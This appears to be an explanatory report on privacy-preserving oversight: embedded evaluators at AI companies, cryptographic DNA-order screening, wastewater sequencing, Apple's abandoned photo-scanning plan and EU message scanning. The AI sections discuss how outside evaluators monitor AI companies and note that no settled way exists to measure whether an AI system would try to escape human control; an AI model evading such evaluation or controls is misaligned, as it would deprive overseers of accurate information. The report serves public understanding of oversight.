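Even taking a sample is riskier for the host. A drug company may have spent years developing a microbe that makes its product, and anyone who leaves with a few living cells can grow more. A test that looked only for listed genetic sequences, as companies already do to screen DNA orders, would reveal much less, but it would not show what the laboratory's work is for.

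### Evaluators with a desk in the building

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders too. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

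His argument is partly that Anthropic's own reports may be incomplete. The company already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights. Someone who works in the building is more likely to notice what the company left out. An evaluator can also ask why a team started a particular training run, which automated checks of computing cannot reveal.

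Arms control has a precedent for stationing inspectors at a site for years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. They could do much of their job from the gate because a missile is large and has to leave the factory. AI evaluators have to see much more of the host's work, because watching what leaves a building would not reveal a decision to ignore a worrying test result.

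In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The six METR evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require them to remove sensitive details.

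METR published its first results in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's ability to disagree publicly on such a point shows that it has some independence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

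| | Challenge inspection | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the inspectors | An international body | A nonprofit working with the company |
| How the host protects secrets | Mainly by limiting what inspectors see | Mainly by limiting what evaluators publish |
| What outsiders learn | Facts related to the treaty, and how far the host cooperated | METR's conclusions, some evidence, and a description of what is missing |
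| Can the host refuse? | No, but it can limit access | Yes, because access is voluntary |

The METR arrangement is therefore closer to an information barrier than to managed access. Like an information barrier, it takes in a great deal of secret information and releases a short conclusion, but people do the analysis instead of a device. The arrangement also resembles the third party that Coe and Vaynman imagined.

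Evaluators under the same limits as Anthropic's own staff could check, without reading what customers wrote, whether the company really runs its misuse classifiers.

### Can anyone check the conclusion?

The warhead instruments could hide the evidence because both sides had agreed beforehand what counted as a pass. METR had no agreed definition of a pass. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it into an overall conclusion. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

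Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra argues that nobody can develop good standards while the evidence stays hidden behind expert opinion. This is a strong objection to treating an evaluator's report as the equivalent of a green light, but a weaker one to having evaluators at all.

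Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There are both safety and business reasons to do this, since a published shortcut might speed up a dangerous race, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

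### Security and independence

Each group of evaluators gives thieves another place to look for a company's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public AI models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Having evaluators work on the company's own machines, as at Anthropic, should reduce this risk because fewer secrets have to leave the company.

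A more basic objection is that the evaluators may be too close to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for accountants would disqualify many evaluators with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR.

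Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That addresses money but not friendships, and METR's public disagreement is only one piece of evidence that friendships do not matter. The point about authority is harder to answer while access remains voluntary, because an AI company can turn evaluators away after a bad report, whereas a bank cannot turn away its supervisor.

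### From an invitation to a legal duty

Legislation could remove the company's power to end the arrangement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development overall. So far, companies have mostly made promises. In September, six signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

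The SAFE AI Act would go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work, though outside reviewers need not work on site. In November the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

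Who chooses and pays the evaluators could matter as much as what they can see. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for evaluators with no financial ties to the companies. The framework also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress looks weaker on this point. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk, from a short list of causes, of more than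 $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of its stated concerns.

Government evaluators would avoid the payment problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier AI companies, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry. But hiring evaluators would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

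Matching those salaries might still be affordable. Putting a team the size of METR's in each of five companies would take 30 people, as many as the Americans at Votkinsk, and cost $15 million to $90 million a year in pay. If Gyges is right that METR has too few people for the job, the cost would be several times higher.

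## Can dangerous DNA orders be caught without reading every customer's order?

A company that makes DNA to order has an easier job than an inspector in a laboratory, because it knows what it is about to make. DNA is a chain of four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T, and researchers routinely order custom sequences online. Nearly all of these go into ordinary research, but a few could help someone build a dangerous virus. Many companies therefore use a computer to compare each order with a list of hazards, and hold back any match so they can investigate before shipping it. This makes DNA screening one of the closest civilian equivalents of Garfinkel's sniffer dog.

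Screening has to protect both the orders, which might show competitors which drug a customer is developing, and the list of dangerous sequences, which might show an attacker what is worth making. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) compares screening with the way printers refuse to copy banknotes. Unlike a printer's description of a banknote, though, a description of a new biological threat could itself be dangerous. The MIT Media Lab therefore wants screening to guard against new threats "without drawing attention to them".

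A DNA company has to see an order to fill it, but it can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the list or showing the order to whoever keeps it. Keeping orders private matters most for benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Customers value these machines partly because nobody outside sees their sequences, and sending every sequence to a screening service would remove that advantage.

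### Cutting orders into windows

Baum and colleagues describe SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. The team included biologists and cryptographers from the United States, China, Europe and Israel, and took no government money to keep the project internationally neutral.

SecureDNA cuts each order into short overlapping pieces called windows. The shortest are 30 bases long, so an order of 1,000 bases contains 971 of them (1,000 − 30 + 1). The software also checks windows of 42 bases and translates the order into the proteins it could produce, which it checks in pieces of 20 amino acids. The curators cut up the hazards in the same way to make a list of windows. They add predicted variants that would probably work like the originals, and remove windows that also occur in harmless genes. The computer then only has to check whether any window in the order is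 on the list.

Accidental matches should be very rare. With four possible bases in each of 30 positions, there are 4<sup>30</sup> possible windows, about a billion billion. If the sequences were random, the expected number of accidental matches would be

windows checked × entries on the list ÷ 4<sup>30</sup>

For 67 million windows and a list of a billion entries (an invented size), this comes to about 0.06. Real genes are not random, and unrelated organisms often share stretches of DNA, so the curators have to remove the harmless stretches.

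### Codes that neither side can make alone

A simple way to compare two secret lists is to hash both and look for matches. This doesn't protect short windows, because someone with the hashes could try likely sequences until one matched. Commitments prevent such guessing by adding random padding, but then the same window would have a different hash each time, and the lists would never match.

SecureDNA uses a secret key instead, which neither the DNA company nor the keeper of the list has. Separate key servers hold it. A check works as follows:

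1. The company's computer turns each window into a number and disguises it with a random value.
2. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised number and send back the result.
3. The company's computer removes the disguise, which leaves the finished code.
4. It sends the codes to a database server, which has the hazards only in coded form and looks for matches.
5. The database server answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

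Suppose a window becomes the number 2, and the company disguises it by cubing it, which gives 8. If the secret key is 5, the key server raises 8 to the fifth power and returns 32,768. The company takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2 to the fifth power. The company gets this result without revealing the 2 to the key server or learning the 5. With numbers this small, either side could work out the other's secret, but the real system uses a kind of arithmetic that makes this infeasible.

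If a single server held the key, a thief who stole it could test guesses about every order and every hazard. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among several servers. In the simplest version of the method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the first three servers get the numbers 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these numbers determine the line and therefore the key, but one number alone is consistent with every possible key. Baum and colleagues give an example with five servers, where any three shares determine the key. The servers apply their shares separately, so they never have to reassemble the key. They also replace the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next replacement.

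The arrangement leaves each party with a different part of the picture:

| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, and whether it matches a hazard |
| Key servers | Roughly how much DNA a company is checking, but neither the windows nor their codes |
| Database server | The order's length, which coded entries it matches, and possibly whether it shares parts with other orders |
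| Scientist who adds a hazard | That hazard, but not necessarily anyone else's |

The key servers also limit how many windows each user can check, so that nobody can rebuild the list by guessing.

The company also receives a signed certificate with the time, the number of windows and the version of the list. It could show the certificate to a regulator or a court without revealing the order. The certificate proves that the company screened something against that list, but a regulator would still need another way to check that the company screened everything it made.

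Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) independently reviewed the system in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They found a weakness in how its parts identified one another, which could have undermined the limits that protect the hazard list. A later version fixed this. They also describe the SecureDNA Foundation as the single root of trust, because it generates the key and issues the certificates. Users therefore have to trust the foundation not to keep a copy of the key, even though the servers later divide it.

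### Sixty-seven million base pairs

Baum's team tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences, totaling 67 million base pairs (each a base and its partner on DNA's second strand), that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system would have denied 0.41% of the sequences.

The team investigated the matches and found no random false alarms. Every denied sequence was closely related to the hazard it had matched. The orders also included 6 million base pairs of DNA made to store computer data, which has no biological purpose, and the system flagged none of it.

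By the standard used for warheads, however, most of these denials were probably false alarms, because they came from real orders and nothing suggests that the customers were attackers. A vaccine laboratory's order for part of a dangerous virus will match the list even if the laboratory has every right to the DNA. SecureDNA is very good at recognising sequences, but it has no way to determine a customer's purpose.

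Baum and colleagues estimate that screening would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, few enough for people to review them all.

The system is also fast and cheap. Screening an order of typical length takes less time than loading most web pages. The prototype's servers could check 10 billion base pairs a year for about $8,000. The team estimates that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA synthesis in the world for the next five years. A $50 computer can run the customer's side on a benchtop machine. No other monitor for catastrophic misuse described so far would cost so little to run across its whole field.

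### A list that anyone can inspect

The Common Mechanism avoids most of this cryptography by not keeping the list secret. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) introduced it to overcome practical obstacles such as the cost of screening tools and the difficulty of using them in many countries. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now maintains the software, which is free, and anyone can read the code.

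According to IBBIS's *commec-databases*, the software first compares an order with statistical profiles of dangerous genes and proteins. It then searches large public databases for similar proteins and DNA to see whether the closest matches come from regulated organisms. Finally, it checks for signs that a flagged stretch is a harmless gene. A company can run these checks on its own computers, so no outside service has to see the order.

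| | SecureDNA | Common Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Exact matches to short windows and predicted variants | Similarity to known hazards and regulated organisms |
| Shortest match | 30 bases | 50 bases |
| Where the comparison happens | On outside servers, in code | On the company's own computers |
| How outsiders can check the list | By testing it with sample orders | By reading it |

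The two designs show that protecting the customer is easier than protecting the list. If the list is public, the company can download it and check orders in private. SecureDNA needs its key servers mainly because it also has to protect the list, and Sherman and colleagues note that much simpler designs would be possible if it did not.

An open list lets scientists find mistakes, ask why an order triggered an alarm, and compare the list with the law. It also shows an attacker what the software can recognise. With a secret list, outsiders can only submit test sequences and count how many the software catches. This is harder to do well than checking an open list, and it gives them little information about why the software missed the others.

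The value of keeping the list secret depends on what is on it. When Baum and colleagues wrote their paper, every hazard in the SecureDNA database was already public, but the choice of variants was not. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that secrecy matters mainly for those variants and for the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues think it matters more than that. The team's account suggests that an open list is good enough for most known pathogens, while a coded list would let scientists add a new threat without announcing it.

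IBBIS also has a funding problem. It asked donors for between $206,000 and $420,500 to fund another year of development, a small budget for software that companies anywhere can use.

### What happens after a match

After a match, the company usually contacts the customer, a step US guidance calls follow-up screening. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says the company works with the customer to find out whether they have the authority to use the sequence and a legitimate purpose for it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's ASPR, adds that everyone who passes such a sequence on should check the recipient and keep a record.

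Most of the privacy loss occurs after an order is flagged. Customers normally tell the company only what to make, but those whose orders are flagged may have to explain unpublished research projects.

SecureDNA lets approved researchers avoid repeating the explanation. A laboratory already needs its biosafety officer's permission to work with a dangerous pathogen. The officer can turn that permission into an exemption token, a signed digital file that lists what the laboratory may order. For example, a team developing a poultry vaccine could get a token for the bird flu strains in its approved project. When a researcher submits the token and confirms their identity, usually with a small hardware key, the database server ignores matches to the permitted hazards. The DNA must go to the laboratory's registered address unless the team makes it on its own machine.

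Each exempted order also triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. The researcher gets the DNA without delay but gives up some privacy, although the biosafety officer already knew about the research.

A company that deletes its order records protects its customers' privacy, but investigators could not trace the source of a deliberate outbreak. Baum and colleagues suggest keeping only coded orders and leaving the old keys with several trusted parties, who would release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for a hazard that nobody had recognised at the time, without reading the other orders.

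### Gaps in coverage

Screening can't catch orders that never go through it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, suggests its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial DNA synthesis. EBRC points out that the true share is unknown.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of providers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. This target is a share of providers, not of DNA produced, so the industry can miss it if many small companies screen nothing, even when the few large companies that make most of the world's DNA do screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

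*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also aims to keep people sufficiently unsure which companies might let an order through. If these targets were met and the 90% applied to companies that screen, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen company would have about a 72% chance of being detected. That might deter many people, but it is much weaker protection than the software's accuracy suggests.

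AI is also making it harder to decide what belongs on the list. A 2025 study in *Science* found that screening tools could miss some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, and developers then updated the tools. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a proof of concept that Google DeepMind has since built for putting a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The mark could help screeners recognise these proteins, but only if the makers of design tools adopt it. Baum and colleagues expect protein design to weaken screening gradually, so even a well-run list will not be a permanent solution.

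### From a voluntary check to a legal duty

The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. Under a new national policy, anyone who buys synthetic DNA, RNA or a benchtop synthesiser with federal life-science funding will have to use an approved supplier. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

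The previous policy relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

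Screening services will also have to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This is a larger change for customers than the screening. If most matches come from legitimate researchers, most reports could concern them too, unless the reporting rules exempt orders they have permission to make. NIST still has to standardise the reporting procedures. A service that sees only codes would have little to report beyond the match and the supplier, so the authorities would need to ask the supplier for other details.

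The biologist Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of *Science*'s coverage. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use and synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

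The policy's main gap is that it does not cover companies and individuals who don't use federal funds. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, one of the bills, from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require all companies that sell to US customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA companies, among the signers of an open letter supporting mandatory screening.

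The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening compulsory. EU ministers agreed on the package's directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but the wider proposals were still under debate in July. The United Kingdom issued guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers to check orders and customers, but it is not legally binding.

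Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to US customers. This seems more realistic than another attempt at international inspections, though it wouldn't give suppliers without US customers a reason to screen.

### Looking for new pathogens in sewage

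Screening is meant to stop anyone from making a pathogen. Monitoring wastewater can detect one after it has started to spread, whether it came from a laboratory or from nature. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats synthesis screening as prevention and biological monitoring as detection.

Most wastewater tests look for a particular virus, such as the one that causes COVID-19. A broader method, metagenomic sequencing, reads a random sample of all the genetic material in the water. Analysts can then look for relatives of known pathogens, or for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week. The method needs a lot of sequencing because most of the material comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. If one fragment in 100 million came from a new virus, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would find only about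 ten.

The water also contains human DNA, from cells people shed. A large sewer mixes the DNA of many thousands of people, which makes it hard to learn about any one of them. The privacy risk is greater when a programme samples a single building or aircraft. Human DNA can reveal ancestry and sex, and with enough of it, someone who already had a person's genetic profile might be able to tell whether that person contributed to the sample.

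Programmes can reduce this risk in two ways. Laboratories looking for viruses can filter out human cells before sequencing, so that the machine reads less human DNA. Software can then compare the fragments with reference human genomes and delete those that match, ideally before anyone stores or shares the data. As with an information barrier that collects a secret and discards it, people have to trust that the deletion happens. The software can also miss human sequences that differ from the references, or delete a piece of a virus that resembles human DNA.

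A result can affect people's privacy even if it includes no human DNA. A report of a new virus in a small hostel may be enough to make its residents targets of suspicion, though the same report about a city identifies nobody.

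## Who decides what counts as a violation, and what stops the list from growing?

SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders in coded form, would work just as well with a different list. If its curators added the genes of a patented crop, the software would flag orders for those genes and still reveal nothing about other orders. The system would then be enforcing patents as well as preventing epidemics.

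Cryptography, shielding and sealed chips limit what an inspector sees of innocent items. But people and institutions determine what the inspector may look for, so it matters who writes the list, who has to agree to a change, and who would notice one. Trask and colleagues were raising this issue when they asked for whom structured transparency is ideal. The best-documented attempt to limit both what is seen and what is looked for is a plan that Apple announced in 2021 and never carried out.

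### Apple's plan to check photos

The plan was to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple (2021) described these steps:

1. Child-safety organisations supply perceptual hashes of known abuse images. Unlike the hash in a commitment, a perceptual hash should stay the same if someone resizes or crops the picture.
2. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations under at least two different governments have supplied. It encrypts this list and builds it into the phone's operating system.
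3. The phone compares each photo with the list during upload and attaches an encrypted result, called a safety voucher. The phone itself cannot tell whether the photo matched.
4. Apple's servers cannot open any voucher until the account reaches a threshold, initially 30 matches. Phones also send dummy vouchers, so that Apple cannot count the matches below the threshold.
5. Above the threshold, Apple can open only the matching vouchers, each of which contains a low-resolution copy of the photo.
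6. A second perceptual hash checks the copies, and then an employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation.

Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues call the underlying method threshold private set intersection (*The Apple PSI System*, 2021). Each matching voucher supplies one share of a key, much like the shares SecureDNA's servers hold, and Apple can rebuild the key only once it has enough shares.

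Apple tested the matching on 100 million ordinary photos and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 30 times worse. If false matches are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an account with *n* photos at a threshold of *t* matches is

*P* = 1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>*t*−1</sup> *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>*λ*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!

where *λ* is *n* divided by a million. For someone with 100,000 photos, a threshold of one match would give about a one in ten chance of a false alarm. A threshold of five would reduce it to one in 13 million. With a threshold of 30, even a library of five million photos stays below Apple's target of one false alarm in a trillion accounts.

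The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that false matches are independent of one another. The research group Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test photos showed, and that the matching might work differently on different kinds of image. A user who took 30 nearly identical pictures of one scene might get 30 false matches at once.

The threshold also means the system cannot detect anyone with fewer than 30 known images. That is defensible for finding collections, but a monitor for catastrophic misuse could not require 30 dangerous DNA orders before raising an alert.

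### What the cryptography could not settle

In October 2021, fourteen security researchers published *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of scanning on people's own devices. The paper credits Apple with using some of the best talent in cryptography and publishing its design before launch. It still concludes that the design was not trustworthy, mainly because only policy decisions would prevent someone from extending the list to other material. The hash of a protest photo would look like any other entry on the list.

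Digital rights groups had already warned that a government could force Apple to add such images. Apple responded with the rule about two governments, according to the technical blog Educated Guesswork. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes. They also doubt that Apple could keep to its rule under pressure, because it had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

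Apple promised to refuse any request to add other images to its list of child abuse images. Its reviewers would also check that flagged pictures showed child abuse before reporting anyone, so a protest photo secretly added to the list would not lead to a report unless someone also corrupted the reviewers. This seems to me a strong safeguard against a tampered list, but it would not help if a government passed a law requiring Apple to report other images.

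Apple also planned to publish a hash of the whole encrypted list with each version of its software, so that users could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. This commitment would have made it hard to target one person with a special list. But the list would change regularly for good reasons, so users could not tell from a new hash whether anything was wrong. An independent auditor could confirm that every entry came from two organisations, but could not check what the images showed, because the organisations would not hand them over.

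Abuse images are illegal to possess, so outsiders cannot examine a list of them. Abelson and colleagues think this problem has no solution, and they call this kind of secrecy incompatible with accountability. A secret list of biological hazards has a milder version of the problem, because cleared scientists could inspect it.

Their other main objection is to scanning on the phone itself. A company that scans its own servers can see only what people send there, but a small change to scanning software on a phone could extend it to files that the owner never uploaded.

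Researchers soon extracted Apple's matching software from a phone and showed how to make innocent pictures with matching hashes. Apple had planned the second perceptual hash for such cases, but it postponed the launch and then abandoned the plan in December 2022 (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). The following year, Apple explained its decision by largely repeating its critics' argument that scanning for one type of content opens the way to scanning for others.

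### Europe's argument over private messages

The European Union has had a similar argument since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The original proposal included scanning encrypted messages. By late 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had also dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages.

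The remaining dispute is about whom companies may scan. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the Council wants to let companies scan all users if they choose, while the European Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) explains that Parliament also insists on a judge's approval. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that, after a negotiating session in September, the Council's presidency noted that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages.

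The two sides also disagree about what counts as a violation. Known images of child abuse can be matched against a list, as Apple planned. To find new images, a classifier has to determine what a picture shows. To find grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for abuse, it has to determine the purpose of a conversation. The definition of a violation is less exact for new images than for known ones, and less exact still for grooming, where the problem resembles telling a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

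The protection of encrypted messages is not secure either. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a proposal from the Irish presidency to remove the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on the phone before encryption, the technique that Apple gave up. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against the Council's plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December, and Reuter thinks agreement is far from certain.

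Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan messages under a temporary EU law. The 2021 version was due to expire in August 2024, but the EU extended it to April 2026. In March 2026, Parliament rejected part of the scanning by a single vote, according to a post by Breyer that Tsai quotes. But Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported another extension in July. The expiry date forced politicians to debate the scanning again and nearly changed the outcome, but it did not end the scanning for good.

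From February 2027, companies will have to publish how many matches and false positives their scanning produces, as Alexandersson notes. Until then, the public has little evidence for judging whether the scanning justifies the loss of privacy.

### When a search reveals only contraband

American courts have considered Garfinkel's example of the sniffer dog. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant or another good reason to open a bag. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that letting a dog sniff luggage in an airport was not a search, because it disclosed only whether the bag contained drugs. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the idea to a car that police had lawfully stopped. The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a sniff that reveals only contraband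 does not invade legitimate privacy.

This argument depends on the dog being accurate. Justice Souter, who dissented in *Caballes*, cited a study in which dogs gave false alarms in 12.5% to 60% of tests.

Justice Brennan had raised a different worry in a 1984 dissent. He imagined a device that instantly detects cocaine, which police could use to test every house as they drove through a neighbourhood. The Court later put some limits on such searches. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it held that bringing a drug dog onto the porch of a house was a search, but relied on the police's physical intrusion onto the property. The decision therefore has little bearing on software on a company's servers. It might matter more if a government ordered a scanner onto people's phones, which are also their property.

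The U.S. Supreme Court set the most recent limit in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres during one hour. The Court held that obtaining such records is a search, however little the police take. It did not overrule the dog cases, and location records show lawful movements as well as crimes. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that something is not a search merely because its output is small.

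Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should treat filtering software like the dog. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) supports using software that identifies someone only when their data very probably match a crime and that withholds irrelevant details. Such searches could solve more crimes and clear people whom the police would otherwise investigate. The article acknowledges that most legal scholars want the strictest controls on these searches, as on any other surveillance. Abelson and colleagues want the same for scanning on phones, which they say the law should treat as wiretapping.

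The article warns that if the software detected nearly every violation, almost anyone could face prison whenever an official chose to enforce the rules. American criminal law covers many minor acts, with harsh penalties, and police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue. Low detection rates now protect people from the full force of these laws. The article therefore proposes that courts require even-handed searches and allow arrests only for conduct that deserves imprisonment.

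Planning a massacre clearly passes that test, so a monitor for catastrophic misuse has a stronger case than most monitors. But *Caballes* is a poor fit for it, because the reasoning in that case depends on contraband, which no one may lawfully possess. A match in a DNA order or a chatbot conversation reveals lawful activity much more often than a crime.

### How the safeguards have held

Apple and others have proposed many ways to keep a monitor to its original purpose, but few have had a real test.

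| Safeguard | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties approve the list | Apple's rule about two governments | Never used, because Apple withdrew the plan |
| Public commitment to a secret list | Apple's published hash | Never used |
| Independent audit | Apple's offer to auditors | Never used |
| Limits built into the machine | Copiers that refuse to copy banknotes | In use, with a narrow purpose |
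| Limits in a treaty | The list of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention | One set of additions since 1997 |
| Expiry date | The EU's temporary scanning law | Renewed, after close votes |
| Warrant | Location records in *Chatrie* | A judge approved a search that covered bystanders |

The limits that have lasted are ones nobody can change quickly or alone. A copier's banknote detector is of little use for anything else, and the analog warhead circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built is also hard to adapt. A list of violations kept in software is much easier to change.

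A warrant can control either the search itself or access to its results. Under Parliament's proposal, a judge would have to approve the scan, so somebody must already be a suspect. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, by Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, applies the control later, to the results. It describes the cryptographic search that Garfinkel cited for finding a bank robber in three sets of phone records. Computers search everyone's encrypted records, but several agencies hold separate keys, so the police cannot open the results without the other agencies. Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* describes this as combining cryptography with checks and balances.

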